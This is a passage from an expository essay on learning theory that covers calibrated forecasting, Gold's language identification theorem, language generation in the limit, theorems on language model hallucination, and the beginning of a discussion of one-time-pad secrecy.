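The inclusion argument works only if the finite learner belongs to the class that the theorem covers, and a learner with less computing power can still fall outside that class. A pocket calculator that uses coin flips is much less powerful than an unlimited deterministic computer, but a proof about deterministic computers may not cover it because it isn't deterministic. A small machine can also fall outside the class if it starts with facts that no Turing machine could compute, or if it uses a different method from the one in the theorem.

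### Rain when the forecast is below one half

A weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, about 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a practical reason to want calibration. A traveler who knows that every city's forecasts are calibrated can follow one rule, such as taking an umbrella when the forecast is above 70%, even in a city she has never visited.

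Foster and Hart (2023) measure failure with a calibration score. If $c_t$ is the forecast on day $t$ and $\bar a(c)$ is the share of rainy days among all days with forecast $c$, the score after $T$ days is

$$K = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(c_t-\bar a(c_t)\bigr)^2 ,$$

which is zero for perfect calibration.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a Bayesian forecaster with coherent probabilities expects to be calibrated. He doubted, but did not rule out, that some prior would give calibrated forecasts whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a page that no prior can. He imagined rain falling with a probability that always differs from the forecast, for example 80% when the forecast is 30%.

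A simpler opponent makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Every day with a forecast below 1/2 is then rainy, and every other day is dry. The forecast is therefore off by at least 1/2 every day, and $K$ never falls below 1/4. The frequency predictor that Putnam's construction defeated, which forecasts $(k+1)/(t+2)$ after $k$ rainy days out of $t$, does as follows:

| Day | Forecast | Weather |
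|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | rain |
| 3 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | rain |
| 5 | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | rain |

It rains on half the days and the average forecast is close to 1/2, so the forecaster looks good overall. But it never rains when the forecast is 1/2, and it always rains when the forecast is lower. The proof works for any function from past weather to forecasts, so more computing power doesn't help a deterministic forecaster.

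### What a coin adds

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated against any opponent. Each day the forecaster chooses a probability for each possible forecast and then draws one at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's program, all past forecasts and weather, and today's probabilities, and may have unlimited computing power, but must choose the weather without seeing the draw. Randomizing would not help against an opponent who saw the draw, because that opponent could again make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 1/2.

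In one simple method, the forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each forecast, the forecaster records its *gap*, which is the share of rainy days among the days with that forecast, minus the forecast itself. If some forecast is unused or has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise the gap at 0% must be positive and the gap at 100% must be negative, so there must be two neighboring forecasts where the lower has a positive gap and the higher has a negative one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with probabilities chosen so that each forecast's probability multiplied by the size of its gap is the same.

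Suppose it has rained on 50% of the days with a forecast of 40%, a gap of +0.1, and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 50%, a gap of −0.2. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Rain would worsen the record at 40% and improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. To a first approximation, the expected damage is proportional to the gap times the day's error:

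$$\text{rain: } \tfrac23(0.1)(0.6)+\tfrac13(-0.2)(0.5)\approx 0.0067,$$
$$\text{dry: } \tfrac23(0.1)(-0.4)+\tfrac13(-0.2)(-0.5)\approx 0.0067 .$$

The opponent's choice makes no difference, and the damage shrinks as neighboring forecasts get closer together. Foster and Hart call this approach *forecast hedging*, because today's errors tend to offset past ones. Adding up the daily changes for forecasts spaced $1/N$ apart gives

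$$\mathbb E[K] \le \frac{1}{4N^2}+\frac{(N+1)(1+\ln T)}{T}.$$

With steps of 10% ($N=10$) and 10,000 days, the expected score is at most about 0.014, while every deterministic forecaster scores at least 0.25 on some sequence of weather. The method needs only a few counts, some arithmetic and a source of randomness. But Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that randomized methods cannot in general reduce the error in excess of a chosen tolerance faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. At that rate, cutting that excess to a tenth takes a hundred times as many days.

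The coin keeps today's forecast secret until the opponent has chosen the weather, but it doesn't help the forecaster compute anything. If we fixed the results of all the tosses in advance, the method would become a deterministic forecaster, and some sequence of weather would defeat it. But which sequence defeats it depends on the tosses. For any one sequence of 10,000 days, at least nine in ten sets of tosses give a score below 0.14. A computer that uses a pseudo-random generator instead of a coin is deterministic, although an opponent would have to know or work out the generator's starting value to exploit this.

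Coin tosses helped neither the learner in the four-object task nor Legg's predictors, which had to guess individual labels or bits. A calibrated forecaster only has to make its probabilities match the observed frequencies in the long run, not guess the next day's weather. This is a modest achievement, because if rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is as well calibrated as one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0%.

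A deterministic forecaster can also succeed if the criterion is slightly looser. Ordinary calibration treats a forecast of 69.9% as separate from one of 70%. Foster and Hart define *continuous calibration*, which pools days with nearly equal forecasts. The frequency predictor passes this test against the opponent in the table, because its forecasts approach 1/2 and it rains on half the days. Other opponents can defeat it, but Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic forecaster passes against every opponent, even one who sees the forecast before choosing the weather. People who act in much the same way on nearly equal forecasts lose little under the looser criterion.

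### One correct bit for each input length

Hints can also take a learner outside a theorem. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $H$ contain the string of $n$ ones exactly when program $n$ halts. No Turing machine can decide which strings belong to $H$, because that would solve the halting problem.

Now suppose a machine receives a one-bit hint with each input. For an input of length $n$, the hint is 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. The machine checks whether the input consists only of ones and, if so, returns the hint. This takes about $n$ steps, so a polynomial-time machine with these hints decides a set that no Turing machine can decide without them.

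Complexity theorists call such hints *advice*. Writing $a_n$ for the hint at length $n$, the machine $M$ satisfies

$$x\in H \iff M(x,a_{|x|})=1 .$$

The same hint must work for every input of a given length. One bit is enough for $H$ because only one string of each length is in doubt. In an ordinary programming language there may be $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits, and one bit isn't enough to determine which of them halt. Even if the hint's length can grow as any fixed power of the input length, no polynomial-time machine can decide halting for every program.

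A machine without a time limit can decide which programs of length $n$ halt if it is given the number that do, which takes at most $n+1$ bits to write down. It runs all the programs until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. The wait is finite, but no computable function of $n$ bounds it.

A predictor that receives a new hint after each bit can learn every computable sequence, which no Turing machine can do without help. After $n$ bits, the hint is the number of programs among the first $n$ that ever print at least $n+1$ bits. Writing this number takes 10 bits at $n=1{,}000$ and 20 bits at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. Legg's predictor for sequences of limited complexity stores a similar count, but that count never changes and covers only programs up to a fixed length.

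If the unlimited machines received the same hints, the inclusion argument would apply again. Theorems about arbitrary functions already cover machines with such advice, because some function has all the hints built in. Advice that depends only on the input's length therefore can't reveal the color of the ball in the closed box. A hint about the color would be new information about the environment.

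Some learners begin with information they didn't work out themselves, such as an animal's instincts or a navigator's printed tables. This information is finite, so a Turing machine's program could contain it too. The uncomputability theorem therefore still applies to these learners, because it concerns a single machine that is right at every length.

Inherited information can still make a large practical difference, because a learner may be able to use an answer it could never have found. It has to trust some of these answers, such as a table entry that lists a program as never halting.

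### The price of Bayesian updating

A learner can also escape a theorem by using a different method. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, compare Bayesian learners with learners in general. By "mechanical" they mean that a Turing machine can simulate the learner. They describe a problem of inductive inference with these properties:

| Learner | Can some learner of this kind solve the problem? |
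|---|---|
| Bayesian, not limited to what a Turing machine can do | yes |
| Mechanical, not Bayesian | yes |
| Mechanical and Bayesian | no |

An unrestricted Bayesian can solve this problem, and so can a mechanical learner that is not Bayesian. Some mechanical learners do behave as Bayesians on it, but none of them solves it. *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry* (Juhl 1993) gives a more general result. For every solvable problem of a broad type, an unrestricted Bayesian with a suitable prior can succeed, but the same is not true of computationally bounded Bayesians.

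Every mechanical Bayesian fails at the problem, but a machine that uses another method can solve it. So even if Bayesian updating is the ideal method for a learner with unlimited computing power, the best computable learner may not use it.

In Kelly and Schulte (1995), *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, an ordinary program outdoes Bayesians that have far more computing power. In simplified form, the hypothesis under test is that an infinite stream of data will list every statement of arithmetic, correctly labeled true or false, and give the smallest example for each true statement that some number exists. No machine can produce this list, even with a halting oracle or an oracle from any finite level above it.

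A program can still test the hypothesis by checking the entries against each other. Suppose the list gives "true" for the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. If some even number is an exception, a later entry will give "true" or "false" for the statement that this number is the sum of two primes. The program can check that entry by trying all the pairs of smaller primes, so it will find either that the entry is wrong or that it contradicts the earlier one. The program eventually rejects the hypothesis if the list contains an error, and only then.

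A Bayesian can't wait for the later entry. If the statement about primes is false, the data refute the hypothesis as soon as the statement is listed as true, and the rules of probability require its probability to drop to zero immediately. A Bayesian that always did this, and kept returning to a positive probability while the list was correct, could be used to work out the whole list. Kelly and Schulte prove that no Bayesian with an oracle from any finite level can even move its probability toward 1 when the hypothesis is true and toward 0 when it is false. The program succeeds because it can keep considering a hypothesis after the data refute it. A Bayesian that could be any mathematical function would also succeed, so the theorem doesn't apply when computation is unlimited.

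### Replies on behalf of Bayesianism

Bayesians can reply that these results depend on the task. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot shows that in predicting the next bit, a computable Bayesian can copy any computable predictor. While the other predictor is still working, the Bayesian's probability stays at 1/2. If the predictor answers after $k$ steps, the Bayesian moves the probability by $1/10^{k+1}$ toward that answer. For a predictor that answers "0" after five steps, the Bayesian gives 0 a probability of 0.500001. The Bayesian always favors the same bit as the predictor it copies, so it does just as well when success means favoring the right bit from some point on.

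The drawback concerns confidence, as Belot illustrates with *self-describing* sequences, which contain a hint about their own source. Each begins with $k$ zeros and a 1, and program number $k$ generates the whole sequence. A simple predictor predicts 0 until it sees the first 1, counts the zeros, and then runs the program with that number. It makes one mistake on each self-describing sequence. On other data, it may run a program that never produces any output, and so never make another prediction.

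No computable predictor that always answers can learn all of these sequences. Given such a predictor, one can write a program that prints $k$ zeros and a 1, where $k$ is the program's own number, and then prints the opposite of each bit predicted. A standard theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own numbers in this way. The resulting sequence is self-describing, and the predictor gets every bit wrong after the first 1. This construction doesn't work against the simple predictor, because that predictor would run the program, the program would need the predictor's output to continue, and neither would ever finish.

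A computable Bayesian whose probabilities stayed clear of 1/2 could be turned into a predictor that always answers. The predictor would compare each probability with a threshold slightly above 1/2 that the probabilities never exactly equal, calculating each one precisely enough to see which side it is on. Such a Bayesian therefore can't learn every self-describing sequence. If a computable Bayesian does learn them all, then for any margin, however small, its probabilities must come within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often on at least one of them. Belot also proves that its prior can't give probability 1 to the set of computable sequences, even if the learner knows that the data are computable. A Bayesian who only wants correct guesses may accept this, but it is harder to accept for one who wants probabilities to express what the learner knows.

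Calibration raises a similar dispute. Forecast hedging adjusts predictions to correct past miscalibration, and Oakes reports Dawid's observation that forecasters can't do this without becoming incoherent. In Bayesians' defense, Dawid pointed out that every Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the sequences on which it would be miscalibrated. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, replies that these sequences are typical by a topological measure of size. Neither measure determines how often a forecaster will meet such a sequence. Weather doesn't depend on the forecast, although a stock price might. Belot grants that the result poses no special problem for statisticians who use Bayesian methods pragmatically, but he disputes the claim that rationality requires people to be certain of success at a task where failure is typical.

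Foster and Hart also accept that Bayesian methods are optimal in many situations. They recommend protecting against the worst case when the prior may be wrong. Calibration gives some protection even if the forecaster does not know the right prior.

Another defense is that the unlimited Bayesian is a standard for judging less capable agents. The essay *Against strong bayesianism* argues against this position. In the theorem of Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, the unrestricted Bayesian solves the problem, so the theorem doesn't refute this defense. But a mechanical learner that adopted Bayesian updating to resemble the ideal would no longer be able to solve the problem, so the claim that coming closer to an ideal is an improvement needs a separate argument.

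## Changing the test of success: language learning and inevitable hallucination

An impossibility theorem can apply fully to a finite learner and still not matter to the people who rely on that learner, because the theorem's standard for success is stricter than theirs. This possibility is central to two disputes, one about how children learn their first language and the other about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will inevitably *hallucinate*, or give false answers that sound plausible.

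### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* treats a language as a set of strings. English, for instance, is the set of its grammatical sentences. An opponent chooses a language from a class that the learner knows and presents its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually present every string. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on, much as in Legg's criterion for predicting bits. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess was right, and it never sees a string marked as ungrammatical.

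Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Take strings made of a single letter, and let the infinite language be $\{a, aa, aaa, \ldots\}$. An opponent presents $a$ repeatedly. If the learner never guesses $\{a\}$, it fails on that language, even though it has seen the language's only string. If it does guess $\{a\}$, the opponent repeats $aa$ until the learner guesses $\{a, aa\}$, then switches to $aaa$, and so on. A learner that makes the expected guess every time sees every string of the infinite language but keeps returning to finite guesses, so it fails on that language.

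The proof assumes nothing about how the learner arrives at its guesses, so it covers any function, and therefore every finite learner, including a child. The classes it rules out include the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize, and the context-free languages, whose grammars allow phrases inside phrases. The finite languages can be learned on their own by a learner that guesses exactly the strings it has seen so far, and the infinite language can be learned by one that always guesses it. This is the weaker form of impossibility, in which every learner fails on some language, but which language depends on the learner.

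The result would change if the opponent also had to present every string outside the language, marked as wrong. The learner could then go through a list of all regular languages and always guess the first one that fits every string seen so far. Each wrong language ahead of the right one would eventually conflict with one of the strings, so the learner would settle on the right one.

### Children who hear few corrections

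Many psychologists believe that children get few usable corrections of their grammar. A child who thought English included a few extra sentences would then hear nothing to contradict the mistake. Yet children end up speaking much like the adults around them. LibreTexts' *Underdetermination and Innateness*, part of an online textbook, calls this tension "Gold's paradox", following a 1979 paper by Steven Pinker, and offers as one solution that much of the architecture of cognition is innate. Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, notes that Brian MacWhinney, who proposed several solutions, also traces the problem to Gold's theorems.

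Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, argues that cognitive scientists have made various false claims about the theorem. The theorem alone certainly doesn't show that children have innate knowledge of language. It implies that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no child could identify every member of the class from every order of presentation. But the possible human languages may not form such a class. Nobody thinks that seven unrelated sentences could make up a human language, so the class of human languages need not contain every finite one. A child may still need some restriction on which languages to consider, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest, but the restriction doesn't have to be knowledge about language. A general preference for simple patterns might be enough.

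Gold's opponent is also very unlike a parent, because it repeats one sentence until the learner makes a particular guess and only then says anything new. The criterion may be too strict, since children don't seem to achieve exact agreement on an infinite set of sentences. Even adults who grew up in the same town disagree about whether some sentences are grammatical. In another respect the criterion is too easy, because it sets no time limit, so a learner that settled on the right language after a billion years would pass.

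### Evidence from missing sentences

In his 1969 thesis, James Horning assumed that sentences arrive at random instead of being chosen by an opponent. A probabilistic grammar gives each of its rules a probability, which makes some sentences common and others rare. Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars from positive examples alone if the sentences arrive with the frequencies that the grammar gives them.

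Suppose two grammars differ only in one construction, which the wider grammar uses in 1% of its sentences and the narrower one never uses. After 1,000 sentences without the construction, the data are about 23,000 times less probable under the wider grammar than under the narrower one, since $0.99^{1000} \approx 1/23{,}000$. The learner can therefore treat the missing construction as evidence against the wider grammar. This inference would be unsafe against Gold's opponent, which can withhold a construction for an arbitrarily long time.

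Horning's result requires the grammar to determine how often each sentence appears. Dana Angluin proved in 1988 that if the frequencies can be anything, a learner can identify no more classes of languages from random examples than from examples chosen by Gold's opponent. Horning's method also searches through grammars one by one, which would take far too long for a grammar of realistic size. His theorem therefore removes one reason to think children can't learn a grammar from examples, but it doesn't explain how they do it.

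### Producing sentences without identifying the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's opponent but gave the learner a different job. After each example, it must produce a new string of its own. Let $K$ be the opponent's language, $S_t$ the set of strings presented by step $t$, and $a_t$ the learner's output. The learner *generates in the limit* if

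$$\exists t^*\ \forall t \ge t^*:\quad a_t \in K \setminus S_t .$$

Every language in the collection must be infinite, because otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Examples include the infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages. The opponent, the information and the learners are the same as in Gold's theorem. The only difference is a looser criterion for success, which makes the inclusion argument inapplicable.

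Arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, positive and negative, illustrate the difference. Some have a smallest member, such as 3, 5, 7, ..., and others extend forever in both directions. No learner can identify all of them. The opponent counts upward from 0 until the learner guesses "every number from 0 up", then presents −1 and continues counting until the learner guesses "every number from −1 up", and so on. Over the infinite sequence, the opponent presents every whole number, and the learner is wrong infinitely often.

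Producing new members is easy, however. Suppose the first two different examples are 7 and 19. The step of the progression must divide 12, so 31 is also a member, whatever the step is and whether or not the progression has a smallest member. In general, the learner can add the greatest common divisor of the differences between the examples to the largest example. This takes only two different examples and school arithmetic, although no learner can identify the same class even with unlimited computing power.

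*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why, for an arbitrary list of languages, a learner can fail if it follows the obvious rule of producing strings from the first language that fits the examples. If a language listed before $K$ contains all of $K$ and more, no example will ever rule it out, and the learner may go on producing strings outside $K$.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by moving to smaller languages. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), their learner builds a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. At step $t$, it produces an unseen string from the last language in the chain that is among the first $t$ languages on the list.

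To see why this works, suppose $K$ is number $z$ on the list. Each earlier language either contains all of $K$ or lacks some string of $K$. If it lacks one, the opponent eventually presents that string, which eliminates the language. Once all such languages are gone, $K$ is a subset of every earlier language that still fits, so $K$ stays in the chain for good, and every language after it in the chain is a subset of $K$. Once $t$ has also reached $z$, every output is valid, though the learner may never know which language $K$ is.

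Comparing infinite languages exactly could require an oracle, but *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that the result still holds for an algorithm that can only query whether a given string belongs to a given language. It also reports that such queries are not enough for a stronger guarantee, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the language but not on the order in which they are presented.

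For a finite collection of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for generation, whichever language the opponent chooses and whatever order it presents the examples in. Identification has no such bound, even with two languages. If one contains all strings and the other only the strings of even length, the opponent can present any number of even-length strings without revealing which language it chose. A generator can produce even-length strings, which are valid in both.

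### The costs of generation

An English generator that produced only "It is very cold", "It is very, very cold" and so on would meet this criterion. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can behave similarly. It may first produce invalid strings, which they compare to hallucination, and later draw its outputs from an ever narrower part of the language. They compare this narrowing to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

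Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found an algorithm that works for every countable collection of languages and whose outputs cover at least half of the target language in the long run. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) explains why no algorithm can guarantee more. The generator can't repeat the opponent's examples, and in the worst case it never produces any of them before the opponent does.

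Panigrahi and colleagues loosen the criterion further, letting the generator err forever as long as its long-run error rate, the share of steps with errors, stays at or below some limit. A generator that erred only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million steps, and its error rate would approach zero. They prove that for some collections, a generator can achieve a long-run error rate of zero but cannot limit itself to finitely many errors. For every rate above zero, there is a collection for which it is the lowest achievable. For one collection, the opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. None of these collections is countable.

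Limits on memory restrict generation less than identification. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, study memoryless generators, which respond only to the latest example. Such a generator exists for every countable collection of languages, provided no example repeats infinitely often and the generator may output an infinite set of strings instead of a single one. By contrast, a learner that remembers only its last guess cannot always identify the target, even when there are only three candidate languages. The proof limits memory but not computation time, so the generator can be any function of the latest example.

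Coverage suffers more. For $k$ languages, the largest share of the target language that a memoryless generator can guarantee to cover, infinitely often, is

$$1\Big/\binom{k-1}{\lfloor (k-1)/2 \rfloor},$$

which is 1/252 for eleven languages. Remembering the last thousand examples does not improve the guarantee, because the opponent can put long runs of uninformative examples between the informative ones. Remembering three examples of the learner's own choice raises it to 1/35.

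Even a generator with unlimited memory may fail if its examples are contaminated. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a formal library of results on generation, considers an opponent who can mix the generator's own earlier outputs in with the examples. If the generator must choose its proposals from a fixed family of languages, three languages are enough to defeat every deterministic generator, whatever it remembers.

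The number of examples can also be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that no program can compute a sufficient number for every pair of infinite context-free languages. For any program, one can write two grammars that have exactly $2^t$ strings in common if the program halts after $t$ steps, so computing a sufficient number would let one decide whether the program halts. For regular languages one can compute a sufficient number, but it may be double-exponential in the number of languages. Arenas and colleagues describe a family in which eight languages need more than $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ examples, although machines of moderate size recognize all of them.

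They also give a simpler case with two languages. With an alphabet of 20 numbered symbols, the first language contains the strings in which each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second language reverses the two conditions. The strings in both languages are those that use every symbol exactly once, and there are $20!$ of them, about $2.4\times10^{18}$. If the opponent has presented all of these and nothing else, any new string the learner produces might be wrong.

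However, this huge number is when the last error could occur, not how many errors occur. A generator can produce unseen strings common to both languages until none are left, guess once, and learn from the next new example which language is the target. If no example repeats, it makes at most one error. So in this case a simple generator is almost always right, even though there is no feasible number of examples after which a generator is certain to be right.

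Recognizing another program's errors can be harder than avoiding errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a detector in Gold's setting that must decide whether a given generator produces strings outside the target language. If the detector sees only valid examples, detection is as hard as identification, so Gold's impossibility result applies. Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages when the detector sees examples labeled valid or invalid.

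### A ground truth that defeats the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, consider models that answer questions. A model is a computable function that returns an answer to every string, and a *ground truth* $f$ gives each question $s$ its one correct answer. The model trains on questions with their correct answers, for as long as its designers like. If $h^{[i]}$ is the model after $i$ examples, it hallucinates with respect to $f$ when

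$$\forall i\ \exists s:\quad h^{[i]}(s) \ne f(s).$$

Under this criterion, a model may make any finite number of mistakes during training, but the finished model fails if it answers even one of infinitely many questions incorrectly.

The theorem states that for every computable model there is a computable ground truth under which the model hallucinates on infinitely many questions at every stage of training. The proof is a diagonal argument. Number the questions, and number each version of the model by how many training examples it has seen. Let the ground truth $f$ assign to question $i$ a string that differs from the answers versions 0 to $i$ give to that question. Version 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question. If question 8 asks for the capital of France and version 5 answers "Paris", then "Paris" is wrong under $f$.

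The same construction works against any list of models that a program can generate, including one that covers every polynomial-time model. But Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any list of ground truths that a program can generate, some model can learn each of them without error from finitely many examples. The impossibility theorem therefore rules out a model that could learn every computable ground truth, much as Putnam's argument rules out a predictor that could learn every computable sequence.

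Xu and colleagues then use the inclusion argument. Their models are "far more powerful and flexible" than real ones, so if hallucination is inevitable for them, it must be inevitable for real models too. This is correct if the task is still to answer every question correctly in every computable world. But users need correct answers about one world, and the theorem doesn't show that this world is one in which a particular model must hallucinate.

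"Hallucination is Inevitable" also presents it as a direct corollary of its theorem that nobody can use language models automatically for safety-critical decisions without aids such as guardrails, databases or human control. This does not follow, because safety depends on how often a system fails in use and how bad the failures are, and the theorem covers neither. Infinitely many sums have exact answers too long for an eight-digit pocket calculator to show, but people rely on it for the sums that fit.

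Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to models that get extra information about the ground truth from databases or other tools. They also say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Under their formal definition, though, "I don't know" is an error unless it is the one correct answer.

Their experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. They asked five models, including Llama 3 and two versions of GPT-4, to list every string of $m$ letters made from $a$ and $b$. There are $2^m$ such strings, so no polynomial-time program can list them for every $m$. But all five models failed at $m=7$, where the full answer has only 128 strings, or 896 letters, and a trivial program could print it immediately. In another test, the models saw examples and then had to return the fifth character of a string. Some model can certainly learn this task, yet all five failed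 on strings of 256 characters. These models from 2023 and 2024 evidently made errors for reasons other than the diagonal argument.

In 2024 Sourav Banerjee and colleagues repeated the claim. They derived unavoidable errors from the halting problem and concluded that people will have to live with hallucinations. But a model could decline to answer when it can't determine whether a program halts, and few users ask that about arbitrary programs.

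### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal theorem. They describe a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs. They object that counting the questions a model gets wrong is a poor way to measure its errors.

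A user can infer almost nothing about a model's error rate from the fact alone that it errs on infinitely many questions. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly makes infinitely many errors, but its error rate is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A model that errs only on the even-numbered questions also makes infinitely many errors, and its error rate is 1/3.

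Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the error rate can be made as low as desired for any ground truth and any distribution of questions. The training answers must all be acceptable, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as the users' questions. The proof uses an algorithm called the *rote memorizer*, which stores every training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer when someone asks a stored question, and a blank otherwise. The ground truth doesn't have to be computable, because a table can hold any finite set of answers.

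The proof divides the possible errors into two kinds. Choose a length $n$ such that at most a share $\varepsilon/2$ of questions have more than $n$ characters, and count all of these as errors. With an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ characters there are at most $N = |\Sigma|^{n+1}$ shorter questions. Some of them are so rare that together they also make up less than $\varepsilon/2$ of what users ask. Each of the rest has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(2N)$, so a large enough training set will probably contain them all. If the number of examples $m$ satisfies

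$$m > \frac{2N}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{N}{\varepsilon},$$

the error rate is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

For an error rate of 1% and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the formula gives these numbers:

| Length $n$ that all but 0.5% of questions stay within | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 10 characters | $4.5\times10^{19}$ |
| 20 characters | $1.7\times10^{34}$ |
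| 100 characters | $2.5\times10^{149}$ |

Each extra character multiplies the requirement by about 27. Large language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than even the first row requires. The number in the last row exceeds Arbital's estimate of how many computations the universe could perform.

Suzuki and colleagues use a no-free-lunch theorem to prove that an exponential amount of data is necessary as well as sufficient, so a cleverer algorithm would not help much in the worst case. They also prove that, without some knowledge of how long questions tend to be, no amount of data fixed in advance is enough for every distribution.

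So the reassuring theorem also assumes unlimited resources. An algorithm that succeeds with $10^{34}$ examples shows nothing about what a model can do with the text that exists. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts of data are huge, and say that a useful theory would have to make assumptions about natural language. They conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including the limits on its computing time, rather than the impossibility proved by the diagonal argument. This seems right, but it is no reason to expect that anyone will find enough data or a good enough algorithm.

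One defense of ignoring rare errors draws on Claude Shannon's theory of data compression. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, a 560-bit code can represent every sequence with at most 130 heads. The code leaves out nearly all of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, but it fails only about once in a thousand uses. The comparison with language models is fair as long as nobody searches for questions that the model gets wrong.

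### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues calculate how often a model must err on facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of ordinary people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model trained only to match the statistics of its text to give the wrong date for at least 20% of birthdays.

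The reasoning uses an estimation method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. Suppose someone records facts drawn at random. If many of them have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The share of records that are unique is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. When a birthday is missing from the data, even a learner with unlimited computing power can do no better than guess one of 365 days. As with the closed box, the limit comes from missing information, so it applies to finite learners too. Unlike the diagonal theorem, this argument also quantifies the errors.

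The limit disappears if the model may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, although it isn't very useful. They attribute much of real models' guessing to the way developers test the models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it.

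"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in a test's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is three points, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. A model that is less sure than that scores better on average by saying "I don't know".

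## When the other agents are limited too: secrecy, cooperation and mutual prediction

Limits on computing power usually apply to a learner's opponents as well as to the learner. When they do, the inclusion argument does not apply to theorems that assume unlimited opponents, and limited agents may be able to achieve some things among themselves that unlimited agents cannot.

### A short key and a long message

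Alice sends Bob a message that an eavesdropper can intercept. Alice and Bob share a secret key, a random string of bits that they exchanged earlier. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon studied when the encrypted text, or ciphertext, gives the eavesdropper no information about the message. Let $\mathrm{Enc}_k(m)$ be the ciphertext for message $m$ under key $k$. A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if, for every two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ of the same length and every ciphertext $c$,

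$$\Pr_k[\mathrm{Enc}_k(m_0)=c] = \Pr_k[\mathrm{Enc}_k(m_1)=c].$$

The *one-time pad* meets this condition with a random key as long as the message. It flips the message bits where the key has a 1, so the message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing, because each of the 16 four-bit messages produces it under exactly one key.

Suppose Alice uses a two-bit key twice. The repeated key must be 0000, 0101, 1010 or 1111, so the message encrypted as 1101 must be 1101, 1000, 0111 or 0010. The eavesdropper can rule out the other twelve four-bit messages. The same counting works for any cipher. Bob has to recover the message, so each key decrypts a given ciphertext to at most one message. A key of $n$ bits therefore leaves at most $2^n$ messages possible, and perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message.

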